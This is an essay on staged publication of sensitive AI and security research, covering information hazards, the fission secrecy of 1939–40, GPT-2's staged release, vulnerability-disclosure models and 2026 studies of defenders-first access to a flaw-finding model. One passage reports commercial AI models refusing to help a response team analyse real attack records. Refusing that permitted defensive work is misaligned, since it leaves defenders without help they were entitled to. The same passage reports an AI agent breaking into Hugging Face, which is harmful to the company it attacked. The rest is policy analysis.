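# Publishing Part of Sensitive AI Research as a Security Policy

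## What staged openness is and why anyone would choose it

Staged openness is the practice of publishing research in parts, at different times or to different audiences, according to how sensitive each part is. It lies between the full secrecy usual in weapons laboratories and the full publication usual in most academic science. US policy uses the term "fundamental research" for work at the open end, meaning basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared openly. Deciding what to publish is difficult for defence-relevant AI research, which is AI work useful to armed forces, intelligence agencies, or those who attack or protect critical systems, whoever pays for it. A university group on a civilian grant can do such work without ever dealing with a defence ministry.

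Suppose a team trains an AI model to find security flaws in the software that runs a city's water pumps. The team now has a training method, test scores, the trained model, a list of flaws in pumps now in service, and working code that exploits them. If the team published everything at once, a criminal gang would get the list at the same time as the pump manufacturers. Keeping everything secret would withhold the list from the gang, but also from most of the engineers who could check the work or repair the pumps.

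Under staged openness, the team decides item by item. It might publish the method and the scores at once. It could embargo the list of flaws, which means delaying publication until a fixed date or until some condition is met, in this case that the manufacturers have shipped a repair. It could give water utilities the model through controlled access, which means sharing sensitive material only with vetted people under agreed conditions. It might never release the exploit code. Or the team could stop at an existence disclosure, announcing that it has a result without saying how it got it. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic did this in December 2026 with weaknesses in internet cryptography, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

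Anthropic had already run something close to the water-pump scheme. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, the company withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic described some flaws that developers had already patched. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text. The hash reveals nothing useful, but once the text is published, anyone can check that it is the one Anthropic held in April. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work.

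### What makes research sensitive

The sensitive part of a project is the component whose disclosure would materially help an adversary, meaning any state, group or person who would use the research to cause harm or defeat a defence. The main difficulty is judging what counts as material help, which depends on the adversary's skills. A list of unrepaired flaws helps a gang that can write attack code much more than one that can't. Sensitivity also declines over time. Once every utility has installed the repairs, the list is mainly of historical interest.

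The usual name for the danger, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogued these hazards but deliberately did not address how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

Bostrom sorts hazards partly by how the information travels. In a data hazard, the specific details are dangerous, as with the pump team's list or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a prepared adversary can work out the details, and sometimes it is enough just to show that something is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because an adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and a defender who dwells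 on one weakness shortens the search. Bostrom also lists template hazards, where others can copy a way of working; signalling hazards, where a communication reveals something about its sender; and evocation hazards, where a vivid account has effects that a dry one would not.

Cutting the numbers out of a paper does not always make it safe. Redaction deals with the data hazard, but the paper still reveals the idea. Redaction can also make the attention hazard worse, since an adversary who notices that something was hidden may infer that the idea is valuable.

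Bostrom also sorts hazards by effect. The most important for defence is the enemy hazard, in which an enemy becomes stronger by obtaining the information. In military research, a country that can keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond its rival's level may not widen its lead by inventing faster. It may only hurry both sides towards more destructive wars.

Cryptographers have a rule that seems to favour publishing more. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when an adversary knows everything about it except the key, the short piece of information that locks and unlocks messages. Designers who follow the principle plan for their system to be exposed, but they don't have to publish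 it. If they do, they lose little and gain readers who may find mistakes.

The principle applies to some AI work. For example, a program that detects intruders only while they don't know how it works is a poor detector. But the principle concerns defences with a key, something small that the owner can change after a leak. It doesn't apply to the pump team's list or to a model that finds flaws for whoever runs it, because neither has a key.

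### What supporters and critics claim

Supporters hold that even partial publication brings outside scrutiny. If a team shows its work only to cleared colleagues, few people can check it. Outsiders who see the method and the scores may notice, for example, that the test was too easy. Publication also reaches defenders the team has never heard of, such as engineers at a small-town utility that is on nobody's list of vetted partners.

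Researchers build careers on publications, so a laboratory that publishes nothing may also struggle to hire. The Strategist's *Balancing secrecy and openness*, an Australian commentary, argues that too little disclosure can destroy public trust in institutions, while too much can undercut their capabilities. It favourably cites the Australian Signals Directorate, which gathers foreign intelligence from electronic systems and also advises Australians on protecting their own. The agency has published its rules for handling the software flaws it discovers, so outsiders can debate the rules without learning what the flaws are. It discloses flaws by default and keeps one secret only when the national interest in doing so strongly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

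A more speculative claim is that publication can draw adversaries' attention and effort towards work that wastes their time or does little harm. A publisher could attempt this through selective disclosure, which means publishing only true statements but choosing which ones. It could go further and use deceptive disclosure, which means publishing false or deliberately misleading statements.

Critics reply that attackers can also read a paper about vulnerable pumps, and may act on it sooner than the utilities do. They also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate a project's sensitive parts from its safe ones, because harmless items can reveal something sensitive when combined. This is called the compilation effect, or mosaic effect. For example, an attacker could learn the type of pump software from a paper, the city from a job advertisement, and the date repairs will finish from a conference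 talk, and would then know what to target and by when.

Withholding research may also give people false reassurance. A team that has withheld its model may think the danger is contained when a rival is months away from reaching the same result independently. Readers can take the soundness of the published half as evidence that the unpublished half is sound too. The objection that selective publication deceives the public is partly moral. Voters, legislators and allied scientists read the same journals as the adversary, so a selection that misleads the adversary will probably mislead them too.

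### The fission silence of 1939–40

Physicists tried a version of staged openness just before the Second World War. In January 1939 news reached New York that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and answered a request for secrecy with "Nuts!", according to Weart's 1976 history *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on the participants' papers and on interviews.

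By the end of March, Szilard's circle had a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Today this would be called an embargo combined with controlled access. Prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan. Fermi disliked it but had accepted the majority's wish to delay. The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, but Joliot refused.

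The French had several reasons to publish. They thought a bomb was many years off, and they doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia physics. They might also lose funding for their work on nuclear power if others published first, and a press report had wrongly stated that an American group already had their result. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and in Weart's account it led to official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

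Physicists began withholding results piecemeal a year later. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a nuclear reactor. Szilard wanted to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, and agreed only when George Pegram, the senior administrator behind the Columbia group, asked him to. German scientists measured carbon later that year, got the value wrong, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If so, this single number was a pure example of a data hazard. Secrecy also had a downside for the Allies, since British researchers too came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

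Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin turned these separate acts into a system of prepublication review, a check of a paper, talk or dataset for sensitive content before its release. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account published in 1945, journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to a subcommittee and told the editors the outcome. Participation was voluntary, but it helped that nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office and that France was falling by June 1940.

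The scheme kept papers out of print, although Soviet physicists noticed the gap in the journals. It also denied researchers prompt publication. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up a publication, and Breit expected to print the papers eventually with their original dates. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to print them.

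### Papers, models and GPT-2

The physicists were holding back papers, but the dispute in AI is often about a trained model, and people confuse the two. A paper explains how to do something, and readers still need skill, data and computing power to do it, whereas a model can do the task for anyone who can run it. If the developer lets people download the weights, the numbers fixed by training, nobody can recall them. The developer can also keep the model on its own machines and let users send it requests. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this controlled, arm's-length use its name. A paper can't be controlled this way, because readers keep what they learned from it.

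Releasing a model and publishing the research behind it are separate decisions. A company may sell a model to millions of people and publish nothing about its training. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper but withheld the main model.

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced it on 14 February. The company released a technical paper, code for generating text and the smallest of four versions. It withheld the larger versions, the dataset and the training code. It said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

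Many researchers disliked it. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributed the controversy to machine learning's norm of sharing advances so that others can evaluate them. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported a largely negative response from academic language researchers, including the accusation that OpenAI was seeking media hype.

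The rest came out over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's closing report, records the schedule. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is a rough measure of its size. OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
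|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code and a program for detecting GPT-2 text |

Outside partners tested the unreleased versions between releases. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the output's credibility, and the average rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the May version to 6.72 for August's and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text. OpenAI thought this was too low to rely on alone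 and acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found none of the feared misuse, only some discussion of it, mostly by people with little technical understanding. They attributed that discussion to press coverage of OpenAI's February announcement, which means the announcement itself created a small attention hazard. They could not observe governments or skilled criminals, so their finding covers only less capable adversaries.

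It is hard to say whether the delay prevented anything. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. The GPT-2 case is also limited evidence about stronger systems, because OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text grew more reliable and coherent.

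Staged release mostly lapsed. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry turned to testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an access platform. Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

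Anthropic withheld a model again in April 2026, when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. This time the evidence of danger was flaws in real operating systems and browsers. The strictest phase was short. Nolan (2026) reported that in June Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release and reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners. By October Anthropic had three tiers of access for security professionals.

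## Weighing a publication: who gains, and how long to wait

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, each company feared that an immediate release would help attackers more than defenders. A team with a sensitive paper has to make the same judgement. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks it into factors that a team can estimate one at a time. The framework covers only the security effects of deliberate misuse, not accidents, economic growth or public oversight of laboratories, so a paper that would harm security on balance might still be worth publishing for other reasons.

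### What attackers gain

An attacker gains little from a paper that repeats what they already know or would soon learn. Such knowledge comes mainly from independent rediscovery, in which someone else reaches a withheld result without access to it. Attackers also trade with each other, so one gang's discovery can soon spread to many others.

Researchers often add that a rival group is about to publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument, because a field in which everybody relied on it could never withhold anything. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible for a journal or a funder that sets rules for many people, but a lone team that follows the advice may still see a rival publish, in which case its restraint will have delayed the result by only a few weeks.

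The attacker must also be able to use the result. Some attackers don't read research or can't follow it. A few papers contain everything an attack requires, while others help only attackers with expensive equipment or long experience. Defensive work can help attackers too, since a full description of an intrusion detector shows how to evade it.

Together, these factors mean that publication matters most to attackers of middling ability, who are skilled enough to apply the result but not to find it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A first-rate intelligence agency may be above it and a petty thief below it.

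Publishing different parts of a project helps different people. The team in the previous section trained a model to find flaws in water-pump software. Publishing its central insight would help strong groups that had not quite thought of it. The code would mainly help weaker groups, because strong groups could write their own from the paper. The trained model would help people who can't afford the training, and finished exploit code would help almost anyone.

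### What defenders gain

Defenders may also have learned the same thing without the paper. They benefit from a warning about one hidden flaw among thousands, but not from one about an obvious misuse. If the warning is new to them, the gain depends on how many more people start working on a solution because of it.

For publication to help defenders, a solution also has to exist. A small change can fix some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works, and some attacks overwhelm any defence. Defenders can sometimes detect attacks on a weakness they can't remove, but this helps only if detection lets them stop or deter the attacker.

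The last factor is how quickly and cheaply the fix spreads. A website's owner can repair the site for every visitor at once, but a pump manufacturer may have to persuade hundreds of utilities to schedule a shutdown.

Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate a bad case with locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, which would have meant replacing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe's other example is worse. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped states build bombs, but a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone design a bunker.

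### Why software flaws are a poor guide to AI

People who find a software flaw usually tell the vendor before they tell the public, a practice called "responsible disclosure". OpenAI used the same term for its handling of GPT-2. Its critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models regardless and that defenders needed to study them.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the borrowing went too far. Software vendors can often write a patch, a small repair to a program, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. New flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers may well know about a flaw before it is disclosed. Under those conditions, disclosure after a short delay usually favours defence.

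Much AI misuse exploits social habits. Criminals have already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that can't be patched like a software flaw. A detector might catch synthetic speech, but somebody would have to monitor calls and tolerate false alarms about ordinary ones. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, which introduced the fake news generator Grover, reports that the articles left after screening out those its detector caught were harder to detect.

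Defenders may learn little from publication, because large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and are often the defenders best placed to rediscover the insight themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases and more often than publishing software flaws does.

They were writing about generated text and voices. Much of the AI work in dispute in 2026 finds flaws in software, where patches do exist, so the comparison fits that work better than they allowed. It is still imperfect, because a patch fixes a single flaw while a published method for finding flaws keeps turning up new ones.

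### Earlier models of disclosure

The software debate had produced several models. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other: "there is no security through obscurity," from computer security experts, and "loose lips sink ships," from wartime posters. He argued that each is right under different conditions, and sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders. The examples below, apart from the minefield, are only illustrations.

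| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: a city street map | Open source: a bug in widely shared code |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the layout of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning to banks about a new fraud |

According to Swire, secrecy works best against a first attack. Soldiers who walk into a hidden minefield have few chances to learn from it. A hacker can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and learn a little each time, so hiding how the firewall works helps less. Swire gave this learning its own variable, L, although Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that the model is only "semi-mathematical" and ranks factors as high or low without assigning numbers.

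Armies can also tell their own side without telling the enemy, and can order units to adopt a defence. Disclosure helps more where there are many outside users, no private way to reach them and nobody who can give them orders. Small water utilities fit that description well, so a paper on pump flaws would fall in the information-sharing cell, where both sides gain a lot and the matrix alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

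Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the effect on security from the publisher's commercial motives. A firm may keep a secret to protect customers or to protect sales, so a reviewer who is told that secrecy protects customers should check whether it also protects sales.

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a 2002 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, showed that openness might make no difference to security. Its theorem rests on a result about software testing. After a long period t of testing and repair, the chance that the next test exposes a failure is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose the vendor hides the source code, which makes every flaw five times harder to find. This slows attackers by a factor of five. But if the vendor's own testers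 also worked without the code, they did only a fifth as much effective testing and left more easily found flaws behind. The two factors cancel, and the chance is again roughly K/t.

The proof requires many independent flaws, random discovery and immediate repair. Anderson never claimed that real systems meet these conditions, and used the theorem to find which departures from them matter. For example, vendors delay repairs, customers delay installing them, and attackers can choose where to look. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker finds one after about a thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about a thousand flaws, and has roughly one chance in a thousand of having found the attacker's.

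Eric Rescorla, whose work Anderson discusses, studied databases of known software flaws and found that discovering flaws reduced the number left to find very slowly. If so, repairing one flaw hardly slows a determined attacker, while announcing it exposes every unrepaired machine to attack. Rescorla therefore favoured longer delays before disclosure. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu wanted either faster disclosure or more liability for vendors.

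*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) examines a case in which a public body keeps a flaw secret for a set period and the vendor decides when to release the patch. If the period is too short, attackers learn of the flaw before a patch exists, and if it is too long, the vendor has little reason to hurry. The best deadline lies in between. The software industry settled on about 90 days, sometimes with 30 more. A deadline does not guarantee a repair. Anderson recalls a vendor that spent an entire grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

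Rescorla and Arora's group disagree partly about facts. Silence about a flaw does little harm if attackers rarely find the same flaws as researchers, but if they often do, every month of silence leaves users exposed without knowing it. Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, reached a related result by modeling a game between vendors, users and a hacker. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unreported flaws with little effort, since such a hacker will attack with or without the disclosure. AI reduces the effort that this search takes.

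### How rediscovery changes the best delay

Whether to publish a flaw immediately depends heavily on how likely attackers are to rediscover it. Suppose a flaw takes 12 months to repair if the vendor works in secret. Publishing it immediately brings in outside help and cuts the repair to 6 months, but attackers can use the flaw at once, so users are exposed for those 6 months.

Under a one-year embargo, users are exposed only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw, and then only from that moment until the repair. Let rediscovery occur at a constant rate of r a year. The chance that an attacker has the flaw by time t is then 1 − e^(−rt). Adding this chance up over the year gives the expected exposure:

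1 − (1 − e^(−r))/r years.

| Policy | Rediscovery rate (r) | Chance of rediscovery within a year | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | any | does not matter | 6 months |
| One-year embargo | 0.5 | 39% | 2.6 months |
| One-year embargo | 1.6 | 80% | 6 months |
| One-year embargo | 3 | 95% | 8.2 months |
| Existence disclosure, then embargo | 2 | 86% | 6.8 months |

The embargo is the better choice until r reaches about 1.6, when attackers have roughly an 80% chance of finding the flaw during the year. This break-even point is sensitive to how much publication speeds the repair. If outside help cut the repair to three months, the break-even point would fall to about 0.6, or a 45% chance of rediscovery.

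The last row of the table is an existence disclosure, which announces that the team has found a serious flaw without giving details. Suppose the announcement raises r from 0.5 to 2, because attackers now know that the search is worth their time, and repair still takes a year. Expected exposure rises from 2.6 months to 6.8, which is worse than either silence or publishing everything. The announcement gives defenders nothing to install, and the outsiders who would have helped with the repair still don't know what to work on.

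A bare announcement can be worthwhile if it makes defenders act. In this example, it would have to shorten the repair from 12 months to about 6.5 months to match silence, and to about 11 months to match publication. It might also prompt precautions that don't depend on the details, such as disconnecting pumps from the internet.

The calculation understates the case for an embargo because it includes months of exposure but not the number of attackers. Any attacker can use a published flaw, while a rediscovered one may be known only to a single discreet group. Two other simplifications overstate the case. Attackers usually need some time to turn a paper into a working attack, so immediate publication would expose users for less than 6 months. And when AI is improving quickly, the rate of rediscovery rises with every month of waiting, though the calculation treats it as constant.

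### Three models from 2026

Three papers from 2026 apply similar reasoning to the release of AI models. All three consider a defenders-first window, in which the developer gives a model to selected defenders before anyone else.

#### Gans: what makes defenders use the time

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs whatever it finds, and the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. Early access gives the bank time, and liability for the harm from a breach determines how hard the bank works in that time.

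Full liability can backfire. An attacker who expects rapid repairs hurries to strike before they are complete, and the bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. Partial liability can be better, even with a window. A longer window strengthens the case for strong liability, because the bank does more of its work while the attacker is still shut out. If delaying wider access does significant harm, a shorter window with partial liability may be best. When AI improves both sides' searching equally, staged access becomes the right choice in more situations, though the best window need not be longer.

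Gans derived these policy results for cases with a single defender and small initial exposure. A volunteer who maintains free software used by thousands of companies generally can't pay for a breach the way a bank can, so liability would be a poor way of making that person work faster.

#### *The Oracle's Gambit*: the gap between the two sides

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the GameSec conference, treats the release of a new AI model as a game in which the laboratory moves first. The laboratory chooses how many weeks defenders will have the new model while attackers remain on the previous one. The two sides then race to patch or exploit one to three flaws. A defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. An attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or take a shortcut by comparing a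 shipped patch with the old software to see what changed.

Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with some probability. The paper's estimates show why a head start might matter. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker's exploit takes about seven weeks on average and the defender's patch takes about ten. If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model in the comparison, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks on average, and the defender usually ships the patch first.

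Giving both sides better models did little good in the simulation. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare score, which mostly measures damage, barely improved, from −13.79 to −13.22. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two flaws, the best window was 24 weeks. Compared with public release, it improved the defender's score by 3.48 and cut attack frequency to 0.27.

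Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's longer list of steps, but their own estimates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. At GPT-4o's success rates, the same calculation puts the defender slightly ahead, at about 35 weeks to the attacker's 39. The attacker takes the lead with later models because exploit writing improves faster than patching.

The estimates are uncertain. They came from a panel of five simulated experts, all played by the language model GPT-5.1, who read benchmark results and guessed the weekly success rates. Landolt and colleagues redrew the rates many times within the panel's range of disagreement, and some defenders-first window was best in 80% to 95% of draws. This accounts for disagreement within the panel, but the whole panel could be wrong in the same direction. The length of the window also depends on an assumed cost of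 delay, and with one flaw it was only 12 weeks.

The most doubtful assumption is that attackers keep using the old model until the laboratory releases the new one. In the game, nobody steals or leaks the new model or builds an equivalent.

#### Commey: whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) focuses on that omission. A state agency might steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital has few such options. If well-resourced attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives those attackers more time with the capability than defenders get.

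In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and defenders have a 50% chance. Releasing the model today raises the chance of having the capability in a year by 39 percentage points for sophisticated attackers and 50 for defenders. But it raises the chance by nearly 100 points for unskilled attackers, who were very unlikely to find a substitute. A release can therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak actors while making dangerous capabilities more widely available.

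A defenders-first window works only if the chosen defenders have their protection running before attackers find a substitute and before public release. If defenders deploy at rate d, attackers find substitutes at rate s, and the window lasts w years, the probability of success is

d/(d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)w)).

If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, d is 0.5 and s is 4. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine. With Commey's baseline rates of d = 2.5 and s = 0.95, the 168-day window from *The Oracle's Gambit* would succeed about 58% of the time.

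Commey compared four policies: controlled access, a defenders-first window followed by release, immediate release of downloadable weights with safeguards, and immediate release of those weights with minimal safeguards. Under the baseline assumptions, a window of 1.72 years did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The window was close to the model's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and immediate release with minimal safeguards in 6.8%.

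These percentages describe the combinations Commey chose to test, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider range. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers take to find a substitute, how quickly access turns into working protection, and how many new attackers an open release would create.

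One incident does show restrictions slowing a defender. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its response team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines, but nobody measured how long the refusals delayed it.

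### From releasing models to publishing papers

The reasoning about timing applies almost unchanged to papers. Commey's formula has the same structure as the rediscovery calculation, with attackers' substitutes in place of rediscovery. In both, an embargo's value depends little on its length and much more on whether defenders finish before attackers are ready. A team that delays a paper for a year gains very little if it tells nobody who could make repairs. Arora's group and Gans add that defenders may need some pressure to use the time, which a publisher can apply by setting a deadline, although it can't impose liability.

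Gans's point about hurried attackers applies when the delay is public. An attacker who already knows about the flaw and learns that repairs will be ready in March has a reason to attack in February. Before announcing when an embargo will end, the team therefore has to weigh the risk of prompting an earlier attack against the benefit of putting pressure on vendors.

The finding that defenders need a lead applies less certainly to published research, because it comes from a race in which both sides use the same tool repeatedly. A paper about a single flaw loses most of its use to attackers once the flaw is repaired, so defenders don't need a permanent lead. A paper that describes how to train a flaw-finding model is closer to the case that Landolt and colleagues studied, because attackers could keep using the method. But they would still have to build the model themselves, so Shevlane and Dafoe's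 question about attackers' ability to use a result matters more for a paper than for a finished model.

Conclusions that rely on controlled access are the hardest to carry over from hosted models to papers, because nobody can take a paper back from someone who has read it, and each additional reader could leak it. Fewer people should probably get early access to a paper than to a hosted model, even though a small group may leave out many of the defenders who need the paper.

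The models also give little detail on how research benefits from being public. Commey includes a general benefit from openness, and the results were sensitive to its size. When a paper is published, part of that benefit is that outsiders can find its mistakes. This may be the main reason to publish, but none of the three models represents it separately.

### Mythos Preview as a defenders-first window

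Anthropic tried such a window when it limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. On 7 April, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. The card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Mythos #2*, said the model could find unknown flaws with minimal human steering and often turn them into working exploits.

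The best evidence that defenders used the time comes from Mozilla. Landolt and colleagues report that it found and repaired 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. But nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found. Firefox also meets nearly all of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions for an easy defence, since one organisation writes the patch and most users' browsers install it automatically.

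The strictest phase was shorter than recommended under the calibrated model. Anthropic made a model of the same class generally available in June, at most 12 weeks later. Attackers may have had alternatives even sooner. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* describes tests in which Aisle, a security start-up, gave cheap downloadable models the code in which Mythos Preview had found flaws. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (fragments of text), detected the best-known flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system.

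Aisle had shown the models where to look, and finding the right passage among millions of lines of code is much of the work. The test is therefore weak evidence that cheap models could have replaced Mythos Preview. It is better evidence about disclosure, because it suggests that once a publisher reveals roughly where a flaw is, others can rediscover it with very little effort. Such a hint could greatly increase r in the earlier calculation.

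UK government testers reported in July 2026 that leading downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 168-day window is about as long as that lag. Commey cautions that a particular attacker could need more or less time than the lag between releases to obtain and use a substitute.

Critics have also objected to the choice of defenders. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) accepts that starting with the largest vendors, whose software resembles the model's training data, was sensible. Industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software are different, and the model is probably least able to find flaws in them without expert help. Early access alone would do less for a hospital or a water utility than it did for Mozilla. OpenAI gave a broader set of defenders tiered access to its own security model,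 GPT-5.4-Cyber. Contributors to Lawfare argue that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run.

By September, vendors were shipping record numbers of patches. Schneier on Security (2026) credits this to AI and counts it as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers. The post predicts that the number of patches will keep rising, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find. If that happens, Rescorla's old finding that the supply of flaws hardly shrinks will no longer hold, and finding and repairing flaws will be more worthwhile than it was.

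AI can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, so attackers can have an exploit almost as soon as the update appears. A utility that installs updates once a quarter is therefore at risk from the day the manufacturer ships the patch, even if the research team embargoes its paper for another year.

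## Dividing a project into publishable and sensitive parts

Real projects contain a dozen or so separate pieces of information, although calculations about delay treat a paper or a model as a single thing to release or keep. A piece that an adversary badly wants may be of little use to a reviewer or a customer. A team dividing its work therefore has to ask what an adversary would learn from each piece and what outsiders need it for.

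In an invented example, a university laboratory funded by a defence ministry builds a system that detects small drones near airports and army bases. Microphones and cameras on masts feed an AI model, which raises the alarm. In dry-weather trials it detects 94% of drones within 800 metres. It does much worse in heavy rain, and it nearly always misses one type of drone with slow, quiet propellers. The ministry plans to install it at twelve sites, starting next spring. The adversary is a group that wants to fly a drone into one of those sites unnoticed.

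| Component | What the adversary learns | What outsiders need it for | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some sites may have detectors | Public debate about surveillance and cost | Publish: people will see the masts anyway |
| Purpose | Which threats worry the ministry | Judging whether the work is lawful and worthwhile | Publish "small drones near airports", but not the ministry's ranking of threats |
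| Theory | Very little, since the physics of propeller noise is in textbooks | Checking that the approach could work | Publish: it adds almost nothing to what attackers know |
| Headline result | Roughly how good the detector is | Comparing it with other systems | Publish, with the conditions of the trial attached |
| Method | Which sounds and shapes the model relies on | Repeating and improving the work | Publish the design and training procedure, but not the alarm settings, which show how quiet a drone must be |
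| Data | Where the masts stand, and which drones the model has never met | Finding errors and testing rival systems | Publish recordings from a test range, but not from real bases |
| Code | Software to search for flaws | Checking that the result follows from the data | Publish the code that computes the scores; keep the installed software under controlled access |
| Weights | A private copy to practise against | Independent testing | Controlled access, because nobody can recall a copy |
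| Performance limits | How to get past the detector | Knowing when not to rely on it | Publish a general warning and give operators the figures |
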